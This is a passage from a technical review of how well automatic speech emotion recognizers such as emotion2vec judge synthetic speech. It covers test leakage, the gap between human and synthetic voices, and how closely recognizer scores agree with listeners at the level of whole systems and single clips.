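Tsai and colleagues compare acted and natural speech more directly, though imperfectly. They took a reference clip and two others, only one of which had the same emotion label, and checked whether the matching clip had the higher emotion similarity to the reference. Chance is 50%. With embeddings from emotion2vec+ large, the matching clip scored higher 62% of the time on acted English dialogues, 55% on acted Mandarin dialogues and 54% on Mandarin podcasts. Language, rather than acting, may therefore explain most of the gap between the English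 dialogues and the podcasts.

### Why a near-perfect score can mean little

Some acted corpora are so repetitive that a classifier can do very well on them without learning much about emotion, and TESS is the clearest case. Suppose a developer shuffles its 2,800 clips, trains on 80% and tests on the rest. For every test clip of one woman saying "Say the word …" angrily, the training set contains about 160 other clips of her saying the same three words angrily. The classifier only has to match the new clip to the group it most resembles. An accuracy of 99% would show that each woman performed her seven emotions consistently, but not that the classifier could recognize anger in anyone else.

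This is a form of *test leakage*, where information from the test is already available in training. The standard remedy is to train and test on different speakers. With TESS, that means training on one woman and testing on the other, so the result depends on how similarly the two acted. RAVDESS has enough actors for a proper split, but both of its sentences still appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could do well on the test and fail on a third sentence.

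Leakage is possible in large corpora as well. Busso and colleagues put each known speaker in either the training set or the test sets of MSP-Podcast, but they note that some unidentified speakers may be in both. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that 26% of the speakers accounted for about 80% of the challenge data they received. When they gave their system extra information about the speaker's voice, average CCC on validation clips fell from 0.659 to 0.636. They concluded that the system had overfitted to the voices in its training data.

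A pretrained judge may already have been trained on the whole test corpus. Tsai and colleagues left CREMA-D and MSP-Podcast out of their tests of the emotion2vec+ models for this reason. High accuracy on CREMA-D is therefore weak evidence of how well emotion2vec+ will handle new recordings. Test practices also differ between studies. *Emobox*, a toolkit for comparing recognizers across many corpora and languages, was developed partly in response to the complaint that few corpora have a sensible, standard split between training and test data.

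### What the common judges learned from

The two main families of judge were trained differently. audEERING fine-tuned its public regressor on version 1.7 of MSP-Podcast, so the model learned from human ratings of mostly unscripted speech. Actors could have influenced it only through the recognizers that selected the podcast clips. Developers who want ratings of ordinary speech have good reason to prefer it, although its valence ratings depend partly on the words spoken.

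The emotion2vec+ classifiers were trained in more stages. According to the *emotion2vec+* documentation, the developers trained the seed model on academic recordings from the EmoBox collection. They then trained the base model on machine-labelled data derived from the seed stage, and the large model on data derived from the base stage. By the end they had selected about 40,000 hours of speech from a pool of 160,000, but they have not described how.

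A chain like this can preserve or even strengthen an early mistake. Suppose the first model learned sadness from tearful performances and now has to label 1,000 clips of quietly sad people. It labels 700 neutral and 300 sad. The developer keeps only the high-confidence labels, say 500 neutral and 50 sad. This filtering raises the share of quietly sad clips labeled "neutral" from 70% to 91%. The second model then learns the mistake from a larger and seemingly cleaner set.

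We don't know whether this happened to emotion2vec+. Machine-made labels can also help, because they let a model train on many more voices, microphones and topics than any academic corpus contains. Labelling errors tend to cancel out if they are random, but not if they are all in the same direction.

Tsai and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that the extra data helped much. The large model was fine-tuned on over 200 times as much data as the seed model, yet in the same matching test the two scored within about two percentage points of each other on all four corpora where both were eligible. The base model, with 24 times as much data as the seed, did worse than the seed on all four. The test used embeddings, so it doesn't show whether the category labels improved.

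Gao and colleagues in turn used emotion2vec+ large to label the emotions in more than 13,000 hours of speech, and trained a reward model on those labels. They adjusted CosyVoice 2 with the reward model, then measured the improvement with emotion2vec+ large. Accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.92 for happy English speech and from 0.52 to 0.76 for sad Chinese speech. If emotion2vec+ large labels quiet sadness as neutral, the reward model has probably learned the same mistake, and the final test can't reveal it. Listeners, or at least a recognizer trained independently of emotion2vec+, would provide a more independent check.

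### What acted recordings are still good for

Acted speech can still be useful. Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues defend it because it gives them control. They wanted to compare people with machines under different kinds of noise, so they needed recordings in which the intended emotion and the sentence stayed fixed while the noise changed. They explicitly deny that acted emotions have any "higher value" than real ones and use them only as reference points.

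The GEMEP corpus shows that acted emotion doesn't have to be extreme. It has a strong and a weak version of each of four emotions, so actors perform irritation as well as hot anger, and depressed sadness as well as desperate sadness. Exaggeration therefore depends partly on what researchers ask for. A corpus could include compassion or calm reassurance if researchers instructed actors to perform them.

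Two other advantages of acted speech, balanced emotions and known intent, are weaker than they seem. Researchers can easily record equal numbers of happy and sad performances, whereas MSP-Podcast has about 30 happy clips for every fearful one. The instructions given to CREMA-D's actors were nearly balanced across emotions, but the labels that Tsai and colleagues used for it are about as lopsided as those of the podcasts. An instruction records which emotion an actor was trying to convey, but only listeners can establish whether the attempt worked. Listeners are also needed to establish whether a synthesizer given the instruction "happy" produces speech that sounds happy.

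The main danger in using a recognizer to judge synthetic speech is that its score measures how closely the speech matches an actor's prototype of an emotion. A synthesizer that says "I'm sorry for your loss" with a sob in its voice may match the "sad" clips in an acted corpus better than one that says it softly and evenly, as a good funeral director would. The recognizer would then give a higher score to the version that most bereaved customers would find embarrassing. This risk is greater for a classifier first trained on academic corpora than for a regressor trained on podcasts, although podcasts also contain few condolences.

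A developer can check for this with a small test before trusting any scores. The developer records several people who deliver such lines well, asks listeners to confirm that the recordings sound right, and runs the recognizer on them. If it labels most of them "neutral", or ranks them below a theatrical reading, a low score for a synthetic voice is no reason to change that voice.

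## Do recognizers trained on human voices work on synthetic ones?

Recognizers trained on human voices often fail on synthetic ones, at least when the task is to name the emotion. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned an emotion2vec classifier on human recordings. It correctly labeled 99.64% of human TESS clips but only 15.31% of synthetic versions, about the same as guessing among seven emotions. On IEMOCAP, its accuracy fell from 71.28% on human speech to 49.58% on synthetic speech.

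A drop like this has two possible causes. The classifier may miss an emotion that people hear, in which case the developer needs a different judge. Or the synthesizer may have failed to express the emotion, in which case the low score is correct.

### Four explanations for the gap

Ge and colleagues used two open synthesizers, CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS2, to speak 3,028 sentences from the language model GPT-4o with specified emotions. The predictions of emotion2vec mostly matched the labels on human recordings from TESS and CREMA-D, but mostly did not on the synthetic clips.

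The classifier did poorly even after four annotators listened to the clips and discarded any in which the target emotion was unclear. Weak expression had been the obvious explanation for its errors, since Ge and colleagues observed that most synthesizers fail to convey distinct emotions. They picked these two as the most expressive open models.

The errors might also have come from a shortage of training data, since emotion2vec had learned from few examples of disgust, fear and surprise. This may explain much of the problem with CosyVoice 2, because the errors, apart from those on neutral speech, were mainly on those three emotions. But emotion2vec also did badly on IndexTTS2's happy, angry and sad speech, even though it had learned from plenty of examples of those emotions. It did badly on the same emotions with Kimi-Audio and GLM-4-Voice, two systems that generate spoken replies in conversation.

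GPT-4o's sentences might also have been unlike anything in the classifier's training data. To rule this out, Ge and colleagues transcribed the TESS recordings automatically and had all four systems speak the transcripts. The words now matched those of the human recordings, but accuracy stayed low.

That left the sound itself. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of emotion2vec on human recordings from IEMOCAP, RAVDESS and TESS. They fine-tuned a second copy on synthetic versions of the same sentences, after the annotators had again removed unclear clips. Then they tested both copies on both kinds of speech:

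| Test clips | Classifier trained on human speech | Classifier trained on synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human IEMOCAP (4 emotions) | 71.28% | 55.67% |
| Human RAVDESS (7 emotions) | 77.88% | 22.12% |
| Human TESS (7 emotions) | 99.64% | 15.00% |
| Synthetic IEMOCAP | 49.58% | 89.20% |
| Synthetic TESS | 15.31% | 91.84% |

The classifier trained on synthetic speech correctly labeled about 90% of new synthetic clips, so these clips must differ consistently from one emotion to the next. But the cues it learned were almost useless on human TESS recordings, where it correctly labeled every neutral clip and hardly any others.

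The synthetic tests were small, with published percentages that correspond to 196 TESS clips and 361 IEMOCAP clips. Always answering "neutral" would have been right on 51% of the synthetic IEMOCAP clips, slightly more often than the classifier trained on human speech. That classifier did worse on synthetic speech overall, but on happy IEMOCAP clips it did better on synthetic speech (80%) than on human speech (64%).

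The 84-point drop on TESS probably overstates how much synthetic speech itself lowers accuracy. The classifier had trained on both TESS speakers and their single phrase, so a near-perfect score on the human clips was almost guaranteed. The synthetic clips probably had unfamiliar voices as well as machine-made sound. A fairer comparison would also test new human speakers saying the same phrase, which Ge and colleagues did not do. Not every recognizer shows the drop. C2SER, which is built on a language model, identified the emotion in 47.50% of the human TESS clips and 54.59% of the synthetic ones.

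### Where the difference arises

Ge and colleagues used *linear probes* to find out what emotion2vec's embeddings contain. They left the encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier, limited to weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, to predict one property of a clip at a time. The clips were balanced across emotions and synthesizers.

| Property to predict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human or synthetic | 99.81% |
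| Which vocoder | 96.25% |
| Which synthesizer | 75.01% |
| Which emotion | 59.86% |

In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, clips from particular synthesizers also formed clusters of their own, and each cluster contained every emotion.

The four percentages are not directly comparable. Guessing is right half the time for human versus synthetic, but only about one time in seven for seven emotions, so 60% on emotion is well above chance. A successful probe also shows only that the embedding contains the information, and the emotion classifier may ignore it. Even so, the result is a reason for caution when comparing different synthesizers by their emotion scores, because one could score higher if its vocoder leaves traces that resemble human recordings. Two versions of the same synthesizer with the same vocoder are safer to compare.

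Ge and colleagues then tested whether token prediction, the spectrogram stage or the vocoder causes the problem. In CosyVoice 2, they replaced the output of the earlier stages with the corresponding data from a real TESS recording. In the results below, the synthesizer also used the original recording as its voice reference.

| What emotion2vec received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The human recording | 83.93% |
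| Audio rebuilt from the recording's spectrogram | 82.43% |
| Audio rebuilt from the recording's own speech tokens | 84.07% |
| Audio from tokens predicted from the text | 34.57% |
| The same, without clips that annotators found unclear | About 50% |

The human baseline is lower than 99.64% here, presumably because this classifier was not fine-tuned on TESS. The vocoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and the spectrogram stage did not lower it. Predicting the tokens from text lowered accuracy by about 50 points, even though the synthesizer could copy from a recording of the same sentence and emotion it had to produce. Accuracy was even lower with more realistic references, such as the other TESS speaker or a RAVDESS actor. Ge and colleagues found the same pattern in IndexTTS2.

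The speech tokens of CosyVoice 2 therefore seem able to carry emotion when they come from a human recording, but this is not true of every token format. *AffectCodec* (2026) cites large-scale evaluations in which turning speech into tokens and back made emotion harder to recognize, by an amount that depended on the bitrate, design and training data. *Emotion-Aware Quantization for Discrete Speech Representations* (2026) finds that aggressive compression disproportionately harms emotion. A synthesizer with coarser tokens could lose some of the emotion even if it predicted every token perfectly.

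### Commercial voices and attempted repairs

Better synthesizers narrowed the gap but did not close it. Ge and colleagues repeated the test with two OpenAI systems of the GPT-4o generation, one that reads text aloud and one that holds spoken conversations. On TESS sentences, emotion2vec recognized the target emotion in 46.42% of the text reader's clips and 64.16% of the conversational system's. On CREMA-D sentences, the figures were 32.94% and 52.63%. Annotators had checked these clips too. Across the study's synthesizers, the share of clips that passed was not strongly related to emotion2vec's accuracy.

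An obvious remedy is to retrain the classifier on both human and synthetic speech. Ge and colleagues had about 40,000 labelled human clips but only 4,000 synthetic ones that had passed the annotators' check. They kept emotion2vec fixed and trained a small network on top of it with the mixed data. The resulting classifier averaged 73% on the human test sets and 89% on synthetic clips of the kind it had trained on.

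The harder test was synthetic CREMA-D, which was absent from the training data. Accuracy dropped to 33% on clips from CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio, which had produced the synthetic training clips. It dropped to 49% on clips from IndexTTS2, GLM-4-Voice and the two OpenAI systems, which were new to the classifier.

Ge and colleagues suspected that the network was relying on each synthesizer's characteristic sound, so they tried *domain-adversarial training*. Two classifiers share the same features in this method. One predicts the emotion, and the other predicts the source of the clip, for example whether it is human or synthetic. During training, the program reverses the correction signal from the source classifier before it reaches the shared layers. The layers then change in whatever way makes the source harder to guess, while still learning to predict the emotion. In effect, they minimize

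emotion error − λ × source error

where λ sets how strongly the training suppresses information about the source. Ge and colleagues tried three definitions of the source:

| Information suppressed | Synthetic TESS, familiar synthesizers | Synthetic CREMA-D, familiar synthesizers | Synthetic CREMA-D, new synthesizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.27% | 32.77% | 49.38% |
| Human or synthetic | 84.18% | 47.30% | 50.21% |
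| Vocoder | 85.20% | 51.35% | 46.88% |
| Synthesizer | 83.16% | 41.22% | 43.87% |

They concluded that the method does not improve generalization. This is right for new synthesizers, where the best result was within a point of ordinary training. But all three versions helped when familiar synthesizers spoke new sentences, and suppressing the vocoder raised accuracy by almost 19 points. A developer could therefore try adapting a recognizer to one synthesizer with a few thousand checked clips, but would have to test it again whenever the synthesizer changed.

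### Is the recognizer wrong, or is the emotion missing?

Ge and colleagues' case against the recognizer depends on their annotators, because only the annotators' check shows that the clips expressed the target emotion. The four annotators were graduate students from the authors' research group. For each clip, they were shown the target emotion and answered yes or no to whether it was clear and strong. Their instructions also listed what to listen for, such as low energy, a slower pace and possible sighing for sadness. Someone who knows that a clip is meant to be sad will probably accept some clips that other listeners would call tired or neutral. A stronger check would have asked people outside the group to name the emotion in both human and synthetic clips without seeing the target.

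The stage-by-stage test is similarly ambiguous, because the drop in accuracy could come from artifacts in the sound, poorer delivery or both. CosyVoice 2 keeps the actor's timing and much of the actor's expression when it rebuilds a recording from that recording's tokens, but it has to generate both itself when it predicts tokens from text. The annotators' filter recovered about 15 of the 50 lost points, which suggests that weak expression accounts for a good part of the loss.

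*Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that token prediction shapes the emotion in synthetic speech. The researchers ran IndexTTS2 on the same sentence with a neutral and an emotional reference, then copied the activity of selected components of the token-predicting model from the emotional run into the neutral one. Copying about 5% of the components raised the pitch by 2.8 semitones for anger and 3.6 for happiness, and lowered it by 1.0 for sadness. Angry speech also became 3.4 decibels stronger and sad speech 3.0 decibels weaker. The experiment used only one speaker and 24 sentences per emotion, but it shows that token prediction controls cues people use to recognize emotion, so an error at this stage can change what listeners hear.

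Listeners, too, often find emotion harder to recognize in synthetic voices. In *Attractive synthetic voices*, Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri (2025) played 75 people the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" in four human and four synthetic voices. The listeners identified the intended emotion in 67% of the human clips and 51.8% of the synthetic ones. The comparison somewhat favored the human voices, because the synthesizers dated from 2022 and had no exact equivalents for some of the actors' emotions. For example, "tired" stood in for sad.

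More recent synthetic voices show a similar weakness. In *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), Mandarin listeners recognized every emotion except fear more accurately in human voices than in AI-generated ones. Listeners in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) could distinguish Qwen3-TTS voice clones from real speech, partly because the clones lacked natural variation in pace and emotional intensity.

But people can recognize some of the emotion in synthetic speech. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026), three evaluators listened to 150 synthetic clips that imitated the delivery of CREMA-D recordings. Their majority vote matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time, and they tended to confuse the same emotions as people who had judged the original actors.

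Weak expression also can't explain all of the human-trained classifier's errors. It should have led the classifier to label many emotional clips neutral and get the neutral ones right, but the classifier missed all 37 neutral clips in the synthetic TESS test. Something about the sound or the voices misled it on at least those clips. Weak expression and unfamiliar sound or voices probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the synthesizer.

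*Beyond Controllability* (2026) reports how a classifier labeled speech from seven synthesizers given written emotion instructions. For five of them, the classifier most often labeled the misclassified clips neutral. For VoxInstruct and VoxCPM2, it labeled 56% to 77% of clips neutral, whatever emotion the prompt asked for. With a recognizer alone, it is hard to tell whether the synthesizers failed to follow the instructions or the classifier failed to detect the emotion.

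Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) come closest to an independent check in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. They had a commercial synthesizer speak 706 scripts twice, once in a neutral voice and once in a frustrated one. The recognizer emotion2vec+ large labelled 82% of the frustrated-voice clips neutral. Ten listeners, who did not know which version they were hearing, judged excerpts from 50 of the pairs and were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

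The audEERING regressor also detected the change, giving the frustrated version higher arousal in 76% of pairs. Graded ratings may therefore preserve differences between synthetic clips that a category label hides. The check is only partial because the frustration was mild, emotion2vec+ has no category for it, and Luo and colleagues had no human recordings of the same scripts for comparison.

Data for a proper test may already exist. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* asked listeners to rate synthetic clips and choose which of five emotions they heard in each, and the sentences come with natural recordings. Researchers could compare emotion2vec's labels for the synthetic clips with the listeners' choices, then collect listeners' choices for the natural recordings and make the same comparison. If the recognizer disagreed with listeners much more often on synthetic speech, the recognizer would be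 at fault.

### Recognizers trained on synthetic speech

If recognizers trained on human voices struggle with synthetic ones, researchers could train them on synthetic voices instead. *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt. It prompted GPT-4o's audio model to play an actor auditioning for a film and generated more than 4,500 hours of speech in four languages, 11 voices and 40 emotions. The speech includes states such as shame and pain, which are hard to record from real people on a large scale.

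Schuhmann and colleagues trained the resulting recognizers, called EmpathicInsight-Voice, on synthetic speech and about as many hours of public recordings. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the training labels for both. The researchers further trained the encoder of Whisper, a speech transcription model, on this material and then fitted a separate small network for each emotion.

For testing, psychology experts rated whether a named emotion was absent, mild or intense in 12,600 synthetic clips. The larger recognizer's scores correlated at 0.421 with the experts' ratings, nearly the same as the 0.416 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model not trained specifically for the task. The experts agreed little with each other, with a reliability of 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which limits how high any model could score. Schuhmann and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to spontaneous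 human speech.

The same team later applied the recognizer to human recordings in *VoiceNet* (2026). It proposed emotions for 3,944 clips of ordinary speech, and three experts checked each proposal. A majority of the experts confirmed 78.85% of the emotions it had marked as present, compared with 35% to 38% of opposite or low-ranked emotions. The recognizer transferred from synthetic to human speech much better than Ge and colleagues found in their reverse experiment. One likely reason is that its training data was far larger and included human recordings. *SpeechSense* (2026) also cites earlier work in which recognizers trained on high-quality synthetic speech were competitive.

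The VoiceNet figures should be treated with some caution, because the recognizer's own predictions determined which emotions the experts were asked about, and agreement among the experts was again barely above chance. The figures are also weak evidence of how well EmpathicInsight-Voice would judge speech from a new synthesizer, because all 12,600 test clips in EmoNet-Voice came from the same GPT-4o model as the synthetic training data. Ge and colleagues' retrained classifiers failed on speech from an unfamiliar synthesizer. A developer who wants to use such a recognizer on another system would first have to compare its scores with listeners' judgments of that system's speech.

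## Do the scores agree with what listeners hear?

Emotion scores match listeners' judgments fairly well on which of several synthesizers is the most expressive, provided the synthesizers differ a lot. They match much less well on which of two clips conveys an emotion better. If a study reports only one of these comparisons, the same score can therefore look reliable or useless depending on which one it reports.

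In the invented example below, two synthesizers each speak three sentences for a funeral home. Listeners rate how compassionate each clip sounds on a scale from 1 to 5, and a speech emotion recognition model scores the same clips.

| Sentence | A: listeners | A: score | B: listeners | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry for your loss" | 4.6 | 0.60 | 2.6 | 0.30 |
| "Take all the time you need" | 4.0 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
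| "We can handle the paperwork" | 3.4 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| Average | 4.0 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

*System-level* agreement is perfect here, since listeners and the recognizer both rank A above B. But *clip-level* agreement within each synthesizer is as poor as possible, because the score rises whenever the listeners' rating falls. A manager could therefore use the score to choose correctly between A and B, but using it to find A's weakest clip would lead them to the clip listeners rated highest.

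Researchers often measure clip-level agreement by pooling clips from all synthesizers, which can hide this problem. Across all six clips, the Spearman rank correlation is 0.54, even though the score ranks each synthesizer's clips in the opposite order from listeners. The correlation comes entirely from A's clips scoring higher than B's on both measures.

Machine translation scores have long shown the same difference. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, a standard score, correlates with human judgments at above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single sentences.

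### Six synthesizers and 25 raters

*EmoVoice* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion similarity scores with listeners' ratings. Six systems each spoke 60 sentences, ten for each of six emotions, and 25 people rated the 360 clips. The researchers then chose 100 clips whose ratings were spread evenly between 1 and 5, and used emotion2vec to score each clip's similarity to a reference recording. The rank correlation between these scores and the listeners' ratings was only 0.40. It was lower still for GPT-4o-audio (0.26) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.20), two general models that accept audio, when they were asked to rate the clips.

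Part of the 0.40 may reflect differences between the synthesizers, as in the funeral home example, so agreement could be even lower among clips from a single synthesizer.

Disagreement among listeners limits how high any such correlation can go, but it probably doesn't explain a figure this low. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026*, the best entry reached a clip-level correlation of 0.785 with listeners' ratings of how well synthetic speech matched its intended emotion. That entry was trained on listeners' ratings of similar clips, so the comparison is loose, but the result shows that ratings of single clips can be predicted fairly well.

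For whole systems, Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94. The underlying averages, with listener ratings from a test with 30 participants, are:

| System | Listeners (1–5) | Emotion similarity | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptTTS | 1.42 | 0.871 | 0.291 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 2.14 | 0.865 | 0.371 |
| EmoVoice, smaller model | 3.16 | 0.910 | 0.395 |
| EmoVoice, larger model | 3.51 | 0.912 | 0.424 |
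| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 3.60 | 0.917 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 4.35 | (reference) | 0.525 |

The 0.94 correlation somewhat overstates the agreement. It is exactly the value for six systems with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, so the calculation must have included GPT-4o-audio, which ranks first by definition because it produced the reference recordings. Without it, the correlation across the remaining five systems is 0.90. The misordered pair wasn't close in the listeners' ratings either, with CosyVoice 2 about 0.7 points above PromptTTS.

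Emotion similarity scores were also nearly the same for the two sizes of EmoVoice, although listeners rated the larger one a third of a point higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that the measure is somewhat useful for judging a system's overall quality but too insensitive for judging single clips or comparing closely matched systems.

The last column, average recall, comes from emotion2vec's category labels instead of its embeddings. It ranks all six systems in the same order as the listeners did, even though it covers only anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech. Yang and colleagues left out disgust, fear and surprise because emotion2vec recognizes them poorly.

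### How much a correct ranking proves

Other studies also find good agreement on whole systems, but they test just as few. *SceneTTS-Bench* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four synthesizers on drama dubbing. For lines that call for high tension, the researchers used a regressor trained on MSP-Podcast and counted how often the predicted arousal or dominance fell below a threshold. Five annotators rated 800 samples, and this measure correlated with their ratings at 0.61 for single clips and 1.00 for systems.

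A random ordering of four systems would match the listeners' order one time in 24. The perfect ranking also depended on two systems with nearly equal scores (81.1% and 81.6% of their tense lines fell short), and Geng and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The clip-level figure of 0.61 is more informative. It is higher than emotion similarity's 0.40, possibly because the measure only assesses whether a line is intense enough and ignores overacting.

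Nguyen and colleagues had 23 listeners judge how well six voice-disguising systems preserved the emotion of recordings from IEMOCAP. The test also included a deliberately neutral synthetic voice. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the seven average ratings each automatic measure could explain (R², where 1 is all of it):

| Recognizer | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on IEMOCAP | Unweighted average recall | 0.82 |
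| Classifier trained on podcasts | Distance between probabilities | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on podcasts | Unweighted average recall | 0.68 |
| Regressor trained on podcasts | Five distance and similarity measures | 0.51–0.66 |

The lowest figure, 0.48, came from checking whether the podcast classifier gave a clip the same label before and after disguise. These results support using a classifier to compare systems, but they rest on only seven points. One very good or very bad system can also inflate a correlation arbitrarily, according to *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021). A voice chosen for its lack of emotion could easily have that effect.

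Systems of similar quality are harder to rank correctly, and developers compare them more often than very different ones. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) tested ROUGE, a popular score for text summaries, on pairs of systems with the small score differences typical in practice. ROUGE's correlation with human judgment on these pairs was close to zero. Emotion scores could well have the same problem, because developers often use them to compare two versions of one synthesizer.

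### Why raw similarities bunch together

*The False Resonance* is the most thorough test of emotion similarity so far. Tsai and colleagues found that random clips have raw emotion2vec similarities of 0.92 to 0.98 because their embeddings share a large common component.

Speech encoders often produce embeddings that point in somewhat similar directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that random pairs of vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer of the speech models it tested. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025), the average for wav2vec 2.0 was 0.46. A few of the numbers in such embeddings are far larger than the rest and largely determine the cosine similarity.

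In all their main tests, Tsai and colleagues used *mean centring*, which subtracts the average embedding before the comparison. Centring can change which of two clips ranks higher, but it doesn't remove differences in voice and wording. Results without centring were about the same or worse, so the failures below come from the more favourable version of the score.

### Emotion against voice and wording

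The main tests used the matching task described earlier, on triplets of human recordings. Each triplet had a reference, a clip with the same emotion and a clip with a different one. With randomly chosen clips, base emotion2vec was right 51% to 56% of the time across six corpora in English, Mandarin and Russian, compared with 50% for guessing.

Random clips differ in voice and wording as well as emotion, so Tsai and colleagues also ran tests that controlled for both. In one test, all three clips had the same speaker saying the same words, so emotion was the main difference. In the *speaker distractor* test, all three clips had the same words, but only the clip with the wrong emotion had the same speaker as the reference. In the *wording distractor* test, all three clips had the same speaker, but only the clip with the wrong emotion had the same words as the reference.

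| Test | emotion2vec, CREMA-D | emotion2vec, MSP-Improv | Three emotion2vec+ models, MSP-Improv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 55.7% | 55.3% | 58.1–63.0% |
| Same speaker and words | 63.1% | 49.8% | 60.0–69.3% |
| Speaker distractor | 43.9% | 37.9% | 51.9–57.8% |
| Wording distractor | 3.4% | 20.1% | 50.1–53.5% |

The most striking result is base emotion2vec's 3.38% accuracy with wording distractors on CREMA-D, where chance is about 50%. In almost 97% of trials, it scored the clip with the right words and the wrong emotion as the closer match. For example, an actor's angry "It's eleven o'clock" would typically score as more similar to the same actor's sad "It's eleven o'clock" than to an angry reading of another sentence.

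Speech models are not always influenced this strongly by the words. TERA, a general speech encoder with no emotion training, was right in 58.8% of the same trials.

The fine-tuned emotion2vec+ models had been trained on CREMA-D, so Tsai and colleagues used only MSP-Improv, a corpus of acted English dialogues, to test them with speaker and wording controlled. Fine-tuning removed most of the bias towards the wrong answer, but the models scored close to chance when there was a wording distractor. Even when the speaker and words were the same, the best fine-tuned model was wrong in three out of ten trials.

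The distractor tests are deliberately harsh. When a developer compares two synthesizers on the same sentence, neither gains an advantage from the wording. Wording matters more when only some of the clips repeat the reference's sentence. Voice is a more common problem, because synthesizers differ in how well they clone the reference speaker. The better clone could get a higher emotion similarity score without conveying the emotion any better.

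### Differences of degree

A useful similarity score should also fall as two clips grow further apart in valence or arousal. Tsai and colleagues tested this on four corpora, using listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. They paired clips with the same arousal to study valence, and clips with the same valence and emotion category to study arousal. They then correlated emotion similarity with how far apart the ratings were, so a perfect score would give a correlation of −1.

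For base emotion2vec, the correlations were between −0.02 and −0.08. The strongest correlation for any fine-tuned model was −0.20, for valence on MSP-Improv, and most were weaker than −0.12. So the similarity of two angry clips gives almost no indication of whether they are equally agitated.

Small differences between ratings may be noise, so a second test used only large differences. One clip had the same rating as the reference, and the other differed by at least one point. For example, an angry reference with an arousal of 4.8 might be paired with one angry clip at 4.8 and another at 2.5. Most people would presumably hear that difference at once. The four emotion2vec models chose the matching clip only 51% to 62% of the time.

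### Four hundred choices between synthetic clips

The tests so far used human recordings and their labels. To test the score on synthetic speech, which it is meant to judge, Tsai and colleagues generated pairs of clips from reference recordings in CREMA-D and MSP-Improv. In each pair, two different systems cloned the reference speaker saying the same words. Five researchers chose the clip whose emotion was closer to the reference, ignoring sound quality, or answered that the two were hard to distinguish.

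The researchers agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The final test used 400 triplets on which at least four of the five agreed, so an automatic score would probably do worse on triplets that divided the listeners.

Emotion similarity from the fine-tuned models matched the researchers' choices between 52.25% and 65% of the time. With 400 triplets, random guessing would score between 45% and 55% in about 19 out of 20 tests. The lowest result is indistinguishable from guessing. The highest is clearly better than guessing, but still wrong on about a third of these clear cases.

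The rate of agreement with listeners also depends on the clips. Base emotion2vec matched listeners only 45% of the time on this set when Tsai and colleagues used the last of its eight main layers. It reached 65.5% on a newer set of comparisons by the same team, which a later section covers.

Using a different layer doesn't solve the problem. Agreement with the researchers' choices peaked at 58%, at the first layer. On human recordings, no layer did much better than chance, and a wording distractor pushed accuracy well below 50% at every layer.

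### Why a good classifier can measure similarity badly

These results are compatible with emotion2vec's high accuracy as a classifier on some human recordings, because a classifier can give no weight to parts of an embedding that affect cosine similarity.

In a simplified example, centred embeddings contain only two numbers. The first is 3 for "It's eleven o'clock" and −3 for another sentence. The second is 1 for angry speech and −1 for sad speech. The reference is "It's eleven o'clock" spoken angrily, so its embedding is (3, 1).

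| Clip | Embedding | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, other sentence | (−3, 1) | −0.8 |
| Sad, same sentence | (3, −1) | 0.8 |

The sad clip gets the higher similarity score because wording changes the embedding three times as much as emotion does. A classifier would still get every clip right, because its final layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and training can set the weight for wording to zero and use only the number for emotion.

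Dividing the first number by ten would reverse the similarities, to 0.83 for the angry clip and −0.83 for the sad one, but a classifier could adjust its weights to give exactly the same answers. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the point that reversible linear changes like this one preserve the information in embeddings but change their cosine similarities. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't show that the distances between embeddings mean anything.

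Two papers disagree over whether cosine similarity itself is to blame. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) found that it can give arbitrary results for some learned embeddings, because their training does not fix the scale of the individual numbers. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is applying it to embeddings whose training never constrained the angles between them. Either way, a developer needs an encoder whose training makes the angles meaningful.

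Tsai and colleagues suggest *contrastive* training, which moves clips with the same emotion closer together and pushes others apart. They suspect that emotion2vec inherited its sensitivity to voice and wording from data2vec, the older speech model it learned to imitate. They haven't tested either idea directly.

### Would category labels be safer?

If a classifier's final layers filter out voice and wording, its labels or probabilities should make a better score than its embeddings. Evidence from whole systems suggests that they do. Ranking Yang and colleagues' six systems by average recall put them in the right order, while ranking them by emotion similarity produced one mistake. Classifier outputs also tracked the average ratings that Nguyen and colleagues collected.

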